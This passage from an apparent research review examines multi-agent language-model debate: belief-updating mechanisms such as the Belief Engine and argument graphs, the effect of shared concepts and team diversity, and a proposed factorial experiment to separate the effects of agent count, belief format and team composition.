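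The agents were fairly resistant to pressure, but the experiment did not include agents without belief boxes for comparison, so the boxes may not be the reason. The outnumbered agent also always started out right. An agent that resists three wrong opponents might resist three correct ones just as firmly, which would make its answers worse. Belief boxes also make changes only partly traceable, because they show when a belief weakened but not which argument weakened it.

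### The Belief Engine

*Belief Engine* (Yang, Flechtner and colleagues, 2026) updates an agent's beliefs outside the debating model. A separate model splits each incoming message into claims and labels each one as for or against the proposition under debate. A scorer gives each claim a strength from 0 to 1. A program stores the claims and calculates the agent's stance, from −1 (fully against) to +1 (fully in favor). The debating model then receives some of the stored claims and instructions to argue for that stance.

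The program works in log-odds. If a proposition has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 75% has 1.10 and 25% has −1.10. Log-odds are convenient because independent pieces of evidence can simply be added together. Each argument of strength s contributes

±ln(1 + ws),

with a plus sign if it favors the proposition and a minus sign if it opposes it. The weight w is called anchoring (a) for arguments the agent starts with and uptake (u) for arguments that come up in the debate. If the contributions add up to L, the stance is

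S = 2 / (1 + e^(−L)) − 1.

Suppose an agent starts with three arguments in favor, each with strength 0.8, and its anchoring is 0.7. Each argument contributes ln(1.56) = 0.44, so L is 1.33, which corresponds to a probability of 79% and a stance of 0.58. An opponent then makes an argument against the proposition, also with strength 0.8. If uptake is 0.4, this argument subtracts ln(1.32) = 0.28 from L and the stance falls to 0.48. If uptake is 1, it subtracts ln(1.8) = 0.59 and the stance falls to 0.36.

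Anyone can repeat this calculation from the stored arguments, so changes of stance are much easier to trace than with a belief box. When two arguments on the same side are nearly identical, the program counts only the stronger one. In a controlled test, presenting the same evidence three or five times left the stance unchanged.

But the rule can't treat an argument as decisive. Uptake never exceeded 1 in the experiments, so no argument could do more than double or halve the odds, even if it was a proof. The rule also keeps counting an argument after someone refutes it. If the opponent's message in the example showed that one of the three opening arguments was false, that argument would still contribute 0.44 and the refutation would subtract only 0.28, leaving the agent more in favor of the proposition than if it had heard neither.

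The controls work as intended. In debates about compulsory voting, GPT-4o-mini agents started at a stance of about 0.93 and faced the same scripted opponent for 15 rounds. They finished at 0.81 with an uptake of 0.2 and at −0.49 with an uptake of 1, so the researcher's choice of setting determined which side they ended up on. The models' messages also closely matched their assigned stances. A GPT-5.4-mini judge rated the stance of 630 messages without seeing the assigned one, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.96 with the assigned stances after averaging repeated messages.

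Yang and colleagues also compared the Belief Engine with agents that revised their own stances, with or without stored arguments. In 150 debates on five topics, the agents started 1.5 apart on the stance scale. Those using the Belief Engine finished 0.53 apart on average, compared with 1.12 and 1.02 for the other two groups. They note that smaller disagreement doesn't establish greater truthfulness or better reasoning.

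Further tests suggest that the convergence depends more on the number of arguments than on their quality, so an opponent that makes several mediocre points may move an agent further than one that makes a single excellent point. Storing each message as separate claims, about six on average, instead of as a single record reduced the final gap by 1.09. Giving every new argument the same strength had no clear effect.

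Strength scores assigned by a language model had almost no correlation (0.09) with people's ratings of argument quality. Scores from a classifier trained on similar ratings had a much higher correlation (0.72). Agents in CHAL choose the strengths of their own entries, so the low correlation is another reason to distrust those strengths.

Finally, Yang and colleagues applied the rule to 2,495 people who had discussed controversial topics online and reported their opinions before and after. The rule's typical error in reconstructing the final opinions was 0.466 on the stance scale, barely better than the 0.489 from assuming that nobody changed their mind. More than half of the people kept their original opinion. Among those who changed their opinion and had received arguments leaning clearly one way, 58% moved in that direction. So the Belief Engine is better suited to testing an assumption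 about how agents update than to predicting how people's opinions will change.

### Argument graphs

The Belief Engine records which side an argument supports but not which other argument it answers. Formal argumentation, a branch of AI, represents arguments as a graph whose links show which ones attack or support each other.

In the simplest version, attack is the only relation between arguments, and an algorithm decides which arguments to accept. It first accepts every argument that nothing attacks and rejects whatever those arguments attack. It then accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. If the only attacks are C on B and B on A, the algorithm accepts C, rejects B and therefore accepts A. If two arguments attack each other and nothing else attacks either, it accepts neither.

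*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) uses this method to check facts. One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole in a man's esophagus. A headline described a burn, but the article under it attributed the hole to a tear caused by vomiting. A scoring model rated the article's text as more credible than the headline, so the text attacked the headline and the algorithm rejected it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrongly answered yes when it received only the passages, but answered no when it also received the credibility scores and the list of surviving passages.

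With ten passages per question, however, the algorithm accepted all of them in 73% to 94% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Adding the scores and the list raised accuracy from 78.2% to 80.3% on one benchmark but slightly lowered it on the other two.

### Argumentative LLMs

A graph can also give each argument a strength instead of marking it as accepted or rejected. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) uses such graphs to decide whether a claim is true. A language model writes one argument for the claim and one against it, then scores both from 0 to 1. In a deeper version, it also writes an argument for and against each of those two arguments.

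An algorithm then combines the scores. If several arguments support a claim, their combined strength is 1 minus the product of (1 − strength) for each one, so two supporters at 0.5 have a combined strength of 0.75. It combines attackers in the same way. If the claim starts at v, the supporters' combined strength is s and the attackers' is t, its final strength is

v + (1 − v)(s − t) if s is at least t, and
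v − v(t − s) if t is greater.

The system calls the claim true if the result is above 0.5. For example, the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works has a supporting argument scored at 0.85 and an attacking argument scored at 0.70. If the claim started at a neutral 0.5, the result would be 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.85 − 0.70) = 0.575. The paper reports 0.75, which implies that the model had already rated the claim at about 0.7 and that the two arguments added only about 0.05.

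Accuracy follows the same pattern. The researchers tested seven models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-4o mini, on claims about common misconceptions (TruthfulClaim), claims that require several steps of reasoning (StrategyClaim) and medical claims (MedClaim). Half of the claims were true. The table gives averages across the seven models for graphs with one argument on each side.

| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
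|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the claim is true | 72.4% | 66.4% | 60.4% |
| Ask for a confidence score | 72.4% | 65.4% | 59.1% |
| Reason step by step first | 74.3% | 67.7% | 62.3% |
| Graph, claim starts at 0.5 | 66.6% | 59.6% | 55.1% |
| Graph, claim starts at the model's own rating | 73.6% | 66.1% | 58.1% |

When the verdict depended only on the arguments, accuracy was 5 to 7 points lower than with a direct question. Starting from the model's own rating recovered most of the lost accuracy, but the graph then did about as well as a confidence score with no arguments. Step-by-step reasoning had the best average on all three sets.

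The graph's main advantage is traceability, because its arguments and scores fully determine its verdict, whereas a written chain of thought may not be what determined a model's answer. A user can also correct the arguments and scores. In one example, a user lowered the score of a fallacious attack from 0.9 to 0.5, which correctly changed the verdict from false to true. Freedman and colleagues prove that raising the score of an argument that favors the claim never weakens the claim. But the guarantee also holds when the user's correction is mistaken, and the graph doesn't explain why the model gave the fallacious attack a score of 0.9.

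To get better arguments and scores, *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) uses the algorithm's verdicts to train the models that write and score the arguments. It also adds "uncertain" as a third verdict.

### Graphs built by several agents

*MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) merges the arguments of three small models into one graph, and GPT-4o mini scores each argument. When the claim started with a score of 0.5, the merged graph's accuracy was 71.5%, 69.5% and 58.0% on the three sets of claims, compared with 72.4%, 64.2% and 57.0% for a plain vote among the small models. When GPT-4o mini also rated the claim itself, the graph's accuracy rose by an average of 13 points, to as much as 83.7%, 80.4% and 73.3%. But GPT-4o mini reached 80.2%, 79.4% and 76.0% without the graph, so the small models' arguments helped a little on the first two sets and hurt on the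 third, which contained medical claims.

*ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph for each answer an agent proposes. Three GPT-4o-mini agents with expert roles answer the question and exchange supporting and attacking arguments. A coordinating model scores the arguments, and the answer with the highest final strength wins. On five of seven benchmarks, the graphs did better than a vote among three separate answers written with a similar prompt. They tied on one benchmark and did worse on the other. The largest gain was on TruthfulQA, from 82.4% to 88.2%.

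The vote was a weak baseline, though. The temperature was 0, so the three answers were probably almost identical. The graph system also makes many more model calls than the three in the vote.

A more direct test compares the highest-scoring answer before the algorithm runs with the winner afterwards. When the agents disagreed, the algorithm corrected more answers than it made wrong on six of the seven benchmarks. Jin and colleagues can also delete one argument's link and recalculate the result to see how much the decision depended on that argument, which an ordinary vote or transcript doesn't allow.

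Near-duplicate arguments are a particular problem in graphs with several agents. Suppose a claim starts at 0.5, with one supporting argument at 0.70 and one attacking argument at 0.85. The claim's strength falls to 0.425, so the verdict is false. If a second agent repeats the supporting argument in different words, the combined support rises to 0.91 and the claim to 0.53, so the verdict changes to true even though no new reason was added. Jin and colleagues therefore filter out arguments that are too similar to existing ones.

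Han and colleagues tested graphs on 2,186 questions about the outcomes of real debates and discussions, such as which side won over more of the audience. Freedman and colleagues' method scored 65.7%, while asking the same model directly scored 74.4% and taking a vote among five answers scored 76.4%. Han and colleagues' version, in which each agent argues from the perspective of one of the original speakers, scored 78.4%. This version starts from the rating of a separate decision model, which scored 77.0% alone. With a neutral start instead, it scored 74.8%.

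The algorithm itself contributed something, since accuracy was 75.1% when a language model made the decision from the same graph and scores instead. However, the task was to predict who had won or persuaded others, not to judge who was right.

### How a structure can preserve mistakes

A belief structure can keep an early error in place after the agent has received better information, as the original code of the Belief Engine did. When a stronger version of an argument replaced a weaker one, the program marked the old version as inactive but left its contribution in the total and didn't add the new one. If an agent with an uptake of 0.4 first heard an argument at strength 0.3 and later at 0.8, the argument's contribution stayed at 0.11 instead of rising to 0.28. The record misleadingly listed the stronger version as active. Yang and colleagues fixed the code by recalculating the total from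 the active arguments each time, but their tests of different uptake and anchoring settings used the old code.

A belief box can have a similar effect without any programming error. If an agent starts with a wrong belief at strength 5, that belief appears in every later prompt until the agent lowers its strength. The agent therefore reads each new argument alongside an instruction to hold the opposite view.

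Belief structures can also give stubborn agents more influence over the outcome. Yang and colleagues paired an open-minded agent (uptake 0.4) with a stubborn one (uptake 0.1). Ten opposing arguments of strength 0.8 would divide the open-minded agent's odds by 16 but the stubborn agent's by about 2. In the debates, the open-minded agent moved towards the stubborn one's position. The rule would produce the same movement even if the stubborn agent were wrong. CHAL has a related bias because it strengthens any entry that survives a challenge.

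In a graph, the claim's starting score can make a mistake harder to correct. If a model wrongly rates a false claim at 0.9, the attackers' combined strength must exceed the supporters' by more than 0.44 to change the verdict, whereas any lead is enough if the claim starts at a neutral score.

Confident first answers are often right, so making agents more willing to change their answers doesn't always help. In Han and colleagues' debate test, when the decision model was at least 80% confident, the graph corrected 25 of its errors and introduced 33 new ones. The graph helped most when the model was close to undecided. An agent should therefore hold on to a first answer only as firmly as its past accuracy at that level of confidence justifies. Researchers can measure that accuracy only on questions with known answers.

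## How shared concepts limit what a debate can find

Agents can vote on, attack and record only the considerations that one of them has raised. In a debate about free will, every agent might ask whether people can be free if prior causes determine their choices. They could give several incompatible answers without any of them asking whether freedom comes in degrees, so that someone with an addiction has less of it than other people. An extra agent that frames the problem the same way will probably miss this question too, and a more detailed record of the existing positions won't include it.

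Agents' shared concepts are the distinctions and ways of framing a problem that they have in common. The hypothesis is that when all the agents in a debate rely on the same distinctions, adding agents or adding detail to their beliefs can rearrange the considerations those distinctions allow, but can't produce a consideration that requires a different distinction.

Agents can share concepts without having correlated errors. Two agents that do a long sum by the same method may make mistakes in different places, so a vote can help. Two agents with different theories of free will may still rely on the same false statistic. Sharing concepts also differs from sharing a language. Agents need common words to understand each other, but they can use those words to define new distinctions, as philosophers often do.

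### Getting stuck in the same place

*Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (Hong and Page, 2004) provides a simple model of how a group stops finding better solutions. Each agent looks for the most valuable item in a fixed set of solutions. Its perspective is a mapping that encodes each solution in an internal language. Its heuristic is a rule that takes an encoded solution and picks others to consider next. The agent stops when none of the solutions it considers is better than its current one.

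Suppose there are six options, and every agent arranges them in alphabetical order.

| Option | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 1 |

Each agent starts at A, looks at the neighboring options and moves if one of them is better. It moves to B and stops there, because A and C are both worse. A hundred such agents would also stop at B. Knowing more about B wouldn't help them, since they would never look at E. Now add an agent that uses the order A, C, D, B, E, F, perhaps because B and E are similar in a way that alphabetical order doesn't reflect. When it takes over at B, it looks at D and E, moves to E and gets 9.

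Hong and Page conclude that a group can get stuck only at a solution where every member would stop, whatever procedure the members use to work together. This is the most defensible form of the shared-concepts hypothesis, but it implies that a shared perspective isn't enough to make a group get stuck. Agents that use the alphabetical order would still reach E if one of them started at D or looked three places ahead instead of one. A persona or a lucky first answer could provide a different starting point without adding a new concept.

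The model also makes the agents' task easier than it would be in a real debate. An agent that looks at E knows at once that it is worth 9, whereas a debater may hear a better position and reject it. All the agents can also represent all six options, so the example shows agents overlooking an option rather than lacking a concept for it. One could model a missing distinction by giving two options the same entry in the internal language, so that an agent can't tell them apart.

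### Diversity, ability and randomness

Hong and Page used simulations to compare diverse groups with groups of high scorers. They placed 2,000 points on a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each agent had three numbers, such as 1, 4 and 11. It checked the points that many places ahead, one at a time, and moved whenever it found a higher value. When it could find no higher value, the next agent continued from there. The table gives the average value that groups reached over 50 trials.

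| Group | Ten agents, numbers up to 12 | Twenty agents, numbers up to 12 | Ten agents, numbers up to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best individual scorers | 92.56 | 93.78 | 93.52 |
| Randomly chosen agents | 94.53 | 94.72 | 96.08 |

The random groups did better because the best scorers tended to use similar numbers and got stuck in the same places. Doubling the size of the random group added only 0.19 points, while a wider choice of numbers added 1.55. This fits the idea that adding new methods helps more than adding agents that use the old ones, although the wider choice also let agents look farther ahead.

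These agents all had the same perspective, since they arranged the solutions in the same circle and differed only in their heuristics. A group can therefore gain from diversity even when its members represent the problem identically. Hong and Page mention similar results for agents with different perspectives and the same heuristic. Perspectives and heuristics are hard to separate outside a simulation. As *The Logic of Diversity* points out, every heuristic implies a perspective, because it responds to some aspects of a problem and ignores others.

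Hong and Page also prove a theorem, often summarized as "diversity trumps ability", that gives conditions under which a random group beats a group of the best agents. One condition is that for every solution except the best, some agent can find a better one. This condition rules out the situation that the shared-concepts hypothesis describes. In the example, no agent that compares alphabetical neighbors can improve on B, so the theorem wouldn't apply to a team of only such agents.

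*Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (Thompson, 2014) argues that the theorem is wrong as stated and trivial once corrected. The theorem needs an added condition that no two solutions have the same value. Its random group is also so large that it almost certainly contains every kind of agent, while its group of the "best" consists of copies of a single agent. With six kinds of agent, for instance, it might compare 50 agents picked at random with the best 50 of 10,000 picked at random, all of them copies of the top agent. Thompson objects that employers can't clone their applicants. Most language model teams do consist of copies, so they are closer to the theorem in this respect, though the copies can give different answers.

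Thompson also argued that the simulation shows the value of randomness, because groups with the highest possible diversity score did worse than a typical random group. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) attributes this result to the score, which compares two agents' numbers position by position. An agent with 5, 6 and 9 and another with 9, 5 and 6 count as completely different, even though they use the same numbers. When Grim and colleagues instead built groups, without randomness, to cover as many different numbers as possible, those groups clearly beat random ones.

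Other replies also favor Hong and Page. Singer (2019), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, defends the diversity explanation and concludes that researchers should be clearer about how they measure diversity. Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, calls Thompson's mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, but values the discussion of randomization. "Incorrect" seems too strong, since Grim and colleagues accept that the theorem needed an extra condition about ties. Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, argues that critics were wrong to dismiss the theorem as irrelevant to real democracies. The shared-concepts hypothesis doesn't depend on who is right about the theorem, because it relies only on the observation about where groups get stuck, which Thompson's criticisms don't affect.

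The argument about measurement implies that a team designer should care more about how many considerations the agents raise than about how different their personas look. Similarly, covering more numbers helps more than using the same numbers in a different order.

Grim and colleagues also found that the advantage of random groups depends on the problem. When nearby points had similar values, so that agents could improve step by step, the best scorers usually did slightly better. Random groups regained their lead when agents could choose from a wider range of numbers, which Grim and colleagues compare to having more conceptual resources. Nobody has measured which kind of problem free will resembles, so we can't use the model to decide which kind of team to choose for it.

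### Latent concepts and shared misconceptions

Estornell and Liu's *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024) applies a related idea to language models. It assumes that a model infers a latent concept and writes a response that expresses it. If the question is whether Abraham Lincoln wrote the letter in the film *Saving Private Ryan*, the latent concept is the scene that features the letter. Hu and colleagues' later argument for debate also assumes that models infer a latent concept.

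In Estornell and Liu's model, the probability that an agent gives a particular response z after reading n messages is proportional to

Σ P(z | θ) × P(question | θ) × P(θ) × P(message 1 | θ) × … × P(message n | θ),

where the sum runs over all concepts θ. Each message multiplies a concept's weight by how likely the agent thinks that message would be under that concept.

Suppose the question alone makes an agent 75% confident in the correct concept out of two, and each message it reads is twice as likely under the wrong concept as under the correct one. Its confidence in the correct concept falls to 43% after two messages and 9% after five, even if every message repeats the same bad argument.

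Estornell and Liu derive three results from this model.

- As a team of identical agents grows, the chance that a round of debate changes the concept they find most likely approaches zero.
- As the number of similar messages grows, the concept they express comes to determine the next response on its own, drowning out the other messages and even the question.
- The more agents share a misconception, the lower the expected accuracy of the debate. An agent has a misconception if a wrong concept seems to it to explain most questions of some type better than the right concept does.

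The published proof of the result about identical agents shows only that they settle on the same concept within a round. If the concepts are distinguishable, it is easy to show that the agents also keep that concept in the next round, because a large number of responses that all express one concept will be strong evidence for it.

These results explain why a team may stay with a wrong concept, but not why it would lack the right one. The formula can't add a concept to the list it sums over, and a concept with a starting probability of zero stays at zero however many messages support it. That matches the shared-concepts hypothesis, but only because the model assumes a fixed list. It also assumes that messages only change the weights of concepts on that list, so an agent can't learn a new concept from a good explanation. Whether real language models can do so is the question in dispute.

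Estornell and Liu change the messages between rounds to weaken the majority's influence. Diversity pruning keeps the messages that differ most from each other, and quality pruning keeps those most relevant to the question. In misconception refutation, a model lists the errors in a message, refutes them and writes a corrected version. The experiments used six agents, ten rounds and models that are now outdated. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for teams with GPT-3.5. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions, and TruthfulQA targets common misconceptions.

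| Task | One GPT-3.5 agent | Six GPT-3.5: debate | Six GPT-3.5: with interventions | Three GPT-3.5, three Llama 3 8B: debate | Same mixed team: with interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 80 | 84 | 85 | 82 | 84 |
| MMLU | 73 | 74 | 79 | 73 | 78 |
| TruthfulQA | 61 | 63 | 69 | 56 | 62 |
| Arithmetic | 53 | 88 | 93 | 76 | 82 |

The interventions raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 5 or 6 points on three of the four tasks. Results for other models were less consistent. On TruthfulQA, where shared misconceptions should matter most, six Llama 3 agents scored 55% both with and without the interventions. Mixing in Llama 3 didn't help GPT-3.5 on any task, probably because Llama 3 was the weaker model.

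The gains are hard to attribute to better concepts. Misconception refutation adds a check to every message and requires several more model calls, but the main comparison has no baseline that uses the extra calls for voting or self-correction. A model that shares a misconception may also fail to list it as an error. The pruning methods compare messages by their sentence embeddings (vectors that represent a text's meaning), and Estornell and Liu note that these embeddings work poorly for arithmetic.

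Later experiments support the claim about majorities. Hao and colleagues' GPT-4o agents were right far more often when most of their peers were right, and a single correct peer seldom led them to the right answer. But the study counted correct answers, not concepts, and an agent may follow a wrong majority even when it has every concept it needs to see the mistake.

### Measuring conceptual diversity

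Testing the hypothesis requires a way to tell a difference in concepts from random variation. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, do this by comparing how much an individual's answers vary with how much answers vary between individuals. They asked models which color they most associate with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" or "obligation". Each of 150 simulated people answered twice. For each word, the score is the average over people of

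|difference between one person's two answers − difference between people| / √2,

where the differences are distances in a color space designed to match human perception. If a person's two colors for "obligation" are 10 apart and different people's colors are 30 apart on average, that person scores 20/√2, or about 14. If a model merely answers at random, both differences are large and the score stays low.

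Human participants averaged 15.82, and none of the models scored close to that. The researchers tested ten open models with 7 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma. They arranged the models in five pairs to isolate the effect of alignment, meaning extra training to produce responses that people or other models prefer. Aligned models scored about 0.5 points lower on average. This difference was statistically clear but small compared with the human score, so alignment seems to explain little of the gap between these models and people.

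A second task asked questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. The researchers used a clustering method to estimate the probability that a population has more than one concept of each word. For human participants, the probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Alignment lowered the probability for models by about 0.08. According to the abstract, no model reached human diversity, but a few non-aligned models did on this task. Most models were no more diverse for politicians than for animals.

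In the second task, the simulated people disagreed at least as often as real people did, but their answers rarely formed separate clusters. Disagreement among agents can therefore be mostly noise rather than a result of different concepts. Demographic personas didn't solve this problem, and unrelated or scrambled text at the start of the prompt raised diversity more than personas did.

These models are small and old, and the concepts are very simple. A narrow range of colors for "optimism" doesn't imply that a model will overlook an argument about free will. Newer studies cover stronger models but mostly measure how similar the models' texts are.

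Jiang and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models are converging on an "Artificial Hivemind". When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, the answers formed two main clusters. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* repeated the exercise in September 2026 with 15 newer models and found more than two clusters on each of 12 topics. It also argues that a high similarity score means little without a baseline, since answers to one prompt share a subject and models may share a writing style.

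*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) points out that counting words can detect repeated phrasing but often misses overlapping concepts. It also describes counting separate propositions or opinions with a model that judges whether one sentence implies another. This method suits debate better, though two agents can hold opposite opinions while using exactly the same concepts.

*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) traces the similarity of models' outputs back to base models, which haven't had alignment training. If that is right, a team of unaligned models would still have much in common. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) reports that answers also become less varied when models must use a structured format. Systems that store beliefs in such a format might therefore narrow the range of positions while making each one more detailed, but nobody appears to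 have tested this in a debate.

People also share concepts, but their concepts vary widely. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review, cites an estimate that a human population holds 10 to 30 variants of the concept behind a single common noun.

### Whether the limit lies in the words

Agents might have more varied ideas than their messages convey. A message contains only the tokens that the model chose, without the alternatives it considered. Pham, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Models Speak Ciphers*, tested a method called CIPHER that keeps more of this information. Instead of choosing a token, an agent produces the average of all the tokens' embeddings, weighted by their probabilities:

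vector = p₁ × embedding₁ + p₂ × embedding₂ + … + p_V × embedding_V,

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

If an agent gives 60% probability to the digit 9 and 40% to the digit 6, an ordinary message might contain only the 9. The CIPHER vector lies between the two, so an agent reading it can still detect the 6. The table shows results for debates between two copies of LLaMA2-70B over three rounds, counting the first answers as a round.

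| Task | Vote among five answers | Debate in words | Debate with CIPHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 64.3% | 64.8% | 66.0% |
| High school mathematics | 41.3% | 39.4% | 41.5% |
| Professional psychology | 74.0% | 74.2% | 75.0% |
| Formal logic | 44.4% | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| Arithmetic | 79.7% | 81.1% | 85.0% |

CIPHER beat debate in words on every task, by 0.8 to 3.9 points, and by 0.9 to 4.8 points with the older LLaMA-65B. Several of the test sets have only 200 questions, so one point on those sets is two questions. Pham and colleagues also tuned the temperature settings for each method, but they report tuning on separate questions only for the three larger sets. Those sets don't include formal logic, which had the largest gain with LLaMA-65B.

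In a further test, using the averaged vectors only when the model was uncertain about the next token worked almost as well as using them throughout, while using them only when it was confident sharply reduced accuracy. This shows that CIPHER helps by preserving alternatives that the model had already given some probability and that a message in words would have discarded.

So words do lose some useful information, but the small gains suggest that this isn't the main limit on these tasks. The vectors also can't supply a concept that neither agent has, because each one is an average of existing token embeddings, weighted by the sender's own predictions. If two copies of a model overlook the same consideration, exchanging vectors instead of words won't reveal it.

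This inference has gaps. The models were not trained to read averaged vectors, so a better channel might help more. All five tasks have an answer key, and a debate about free will might lose more information when put into words than a debate about arithmetic does. CIPHER also requires models to share a token vocabulary, which excludes many of the mixed teams whose concepts might differ most.

### Missing concepts and unused ones

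The shared-concepts hypothesis is still a conjecture. None of these experiments has shown that a whole team missed a particular consideration because its members framed the problem in the same way, or that giving the team that consideration would have improved the debate. Several objections also limit how strong the hypothesis can be.

Language models learn from texts in many intellectual traditions, so they probably seldom lack a well-known concept altogether. The agents in a debate are more likely to share habits about which concepts to use. A model may be able to explain the Buddhist view that there is no lasting self, yet never mention it when asked whether people have free will. This weaker limit is also a more hopeful one, because a prompt can change a habit. Yao's experiments support this explanation, since new personas brought in new categories of opinion. But debate can also remove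 a perspective that was there at the start. CHAL's Supernaturalist, for example, ended up arguing from neuroscience.

Agents can also combine concepts they already have. For example, the idea that freedom comes in degrees combines the concept of freedom with that of a scale. If every such combination counts as a rearrangement, the hypothesis rules out almost nothing, because almost any new consideration combines old ones. If the hypothesis instead implies that agents with the same concepts never find new combinations, it is almost certainly false. Testing it requires specifying in advance which considerations the agents' usual framing leaves out. Otherwise, anyone can blame a disappointing debate on a missing concept after the fact.

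Retrieval and other tools could bring in ideas from outside the team. Hong and Page leave learning out of their model but suggest that agents could learn by acquiring new perspectives and heuristics. An agent that searches a library may find an author who divides the problem differently. However, the agent words its search in the concepts it already uses. A search for "free will and determinism" will mostly return texts that treat determinism as the central issue, and the agent may interpret the exceptions in the same terms.

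Even a useful new concept can be hard for others to understand. Hong and Page note that people with different perspectives may have trouble understanding each other's solutions, and suggest that firms may therefore want employees with similar perspectives but different heuristics. A debating agent that framed the question in an unfamiliar way would face the same difficulty, because it would have to explain the new distinction in terms the other agents already use before they could judge whether it matters.

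## How to test the effects of agent count and belief structure

Most experiments on debate change several things at once. Adding an agent often also means adding a new persona, a stronger model or more criticism, and introducing a belief record also adds writing and rules. This section describes a proposed experiment that could separate these causes, the measures it would need, and the results that would count for or against each hypothesis.

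### The basic design

The experiment varies three things:

- **Number of agents:** 1, 2, 3, 5 or 10
- **Belief format:** free text, an unlinked list or a linked graph
- **Team type:** same-model or mixed-model

Running every combination, called a factorial design, shows whether one factor changes the effect of another. For example, linked beliefs might help ten agents more than they help two. There are 30 combinations, or cells, but a lone agent can't form a mixed team, so 27 remain.

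In the free-text format, an agent explains its answer in ordinary paragraphs. In the list format, it writes separate entries for its claims, definitions, evidence and confidence. The graph format adds links between these entries, and when an agent changes an entry, a program flags everything that depends on it. Comparing the graph with the list measures the effect of the links.

Belief records are usually longer than ordinary messages, and the extra writing might improve results by itself. If graph agents write 1,500 tokens per revision, free-text agents should write 1,500 too. A short free-text version, run with only three agents, would show how much the extra writing contributes.

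The agents have no personas, so adding an agent doesn't also add a new kind of expert. They all receive the same packet of real sources, and a program rejects citations to anything else, because CHAL's agents seem to have invented studies. Each agent writes its first answer in free text before converting it to the assigned format, so all three formats start from identical first answers and a structured format can't make those answers less varied.

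Mixed teams draw on five models that score about equally well alone. In mixed teams of two, three and five, each agent is a different model, and a mixed team of ten uses each model twice. For same-model teams, the researchers pick one of the five models at random for each question. Both team types use the five models about equally often, so neither type has better models overall.

The questions with an answer key should range from easy to hard. *PACE* cites a study by Kim and colleagues of 260 tool-using configurations. In that study, multiple agents helped less as the single agent improved, and they did worse than the single agent once it scored above about 45%. That threshold may not apply to debate, but a test with only easy questions could miss a real benefit.

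### Three controls for every cell

Each debate needs three controls, which differ in what an agent reads before it revises.

| Condition | What each agent reads before revising |
|---|---|
| Independent voting | nothing, because there is no revision |
| Self-revision | its own earlier answer |
| Irrelevant text | its own earlier answer, plus messages of equal length about other questions |
| Debate | its own earlier answer, plus the other agents' messages |

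If self-revision beats a vote on the first answers, reconsidering helps. If irrelevant text does worse than self-revision, longer prompts hurt performance. The difference between debate and irrelevant text measures the effect of the messages' content. Qian made a similar comparison on opinion questions, replacing another agent's argument with neutral filler of the same length and leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged.

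Contested questions can't be settled by a vote. The equivalent control is to pool the considerations from separate answers and remove the duplicates.

Self-revising agents never read each other's answers, so one set of ten can serve as the control for every smaller team. With two revisions per agent, debate and irrelevant text take 40 calls each and self-revision takes 20, for a total of 100 calls for each combination of format and team type, or 600 per question. With 1,250 questions, the revisions alone would take 750,000 calls. A first stage with fewer calls could leave out the ten-agent teams and use forecasts from the smaller teams to decide whether to run the larger ones.

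### Matching budgets

The number of votes that makes a fair comparison with debate depends on how one measures the budget. Suppose a question takes 200 tokens and each message 500. The agents answer once and revise twice, reading all the latest messages, including their own, before each revision. The table shows how many independent answers would use the same budget as the debate.

| Debating agents | Equal calls | Equal cost, if reading a token costs a fifth as much as writing one | Equal total tokens |
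|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 12 | 22 |
| 5 | 15 | 24 | 51 |
| 10 | 30 | 67 | 173 |

The researchers should report the vote's accuracy at all three budgets. If debate is more accurate than the vote at each one, its advantage doesn't depend on the choice of measure.

Researchers should also match the number of tokens that agents actually use, because agents often stop well before their limit. In *The Cost of Consensus*, a single Qwen agent with ten times the usual output limit improved its accuracy on GSM-Hard from 25.6% to 43.5%, but it used only 630 tokens, about three times as many as before. Self-revision reached 61.0% with 5,396 tokens, and debate reached 58.8% with 18,240. Researchers should therefore run the debates first, record their token use, and then draw independent answers until the totals match.

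On contested questions, each round consists of challenges, replies and revisions, as in CHAL. There is no adjudicator, because the adjudicator's values can change which agent wins. If every agent challenges every other five times per round for five rounds, CHAL's formula gives 50 exchanges for two agents, 150 for three and 500 for five. Two agents would need 15 rounds to reach the three-agent total and 50 rounds to reach the five-agent total.

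Teams with the same number of exchanges can use different numbers of tokens. In Giovannelli and Kent's experiment, three agents had three times as many exchanges as two but read and wrote only about 2.4 times as many tokens. At that rate, two agents would match the token use of three after about 12 rounds. Late rounds may also do little to improve accuracy. In a test of ten mixed teams in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% with the first exchange and then stayed flat through the fifth round. Giving two agents 15 rounds could therefore match the number of exchanges, but most of those exchanges might not improve accuracy.

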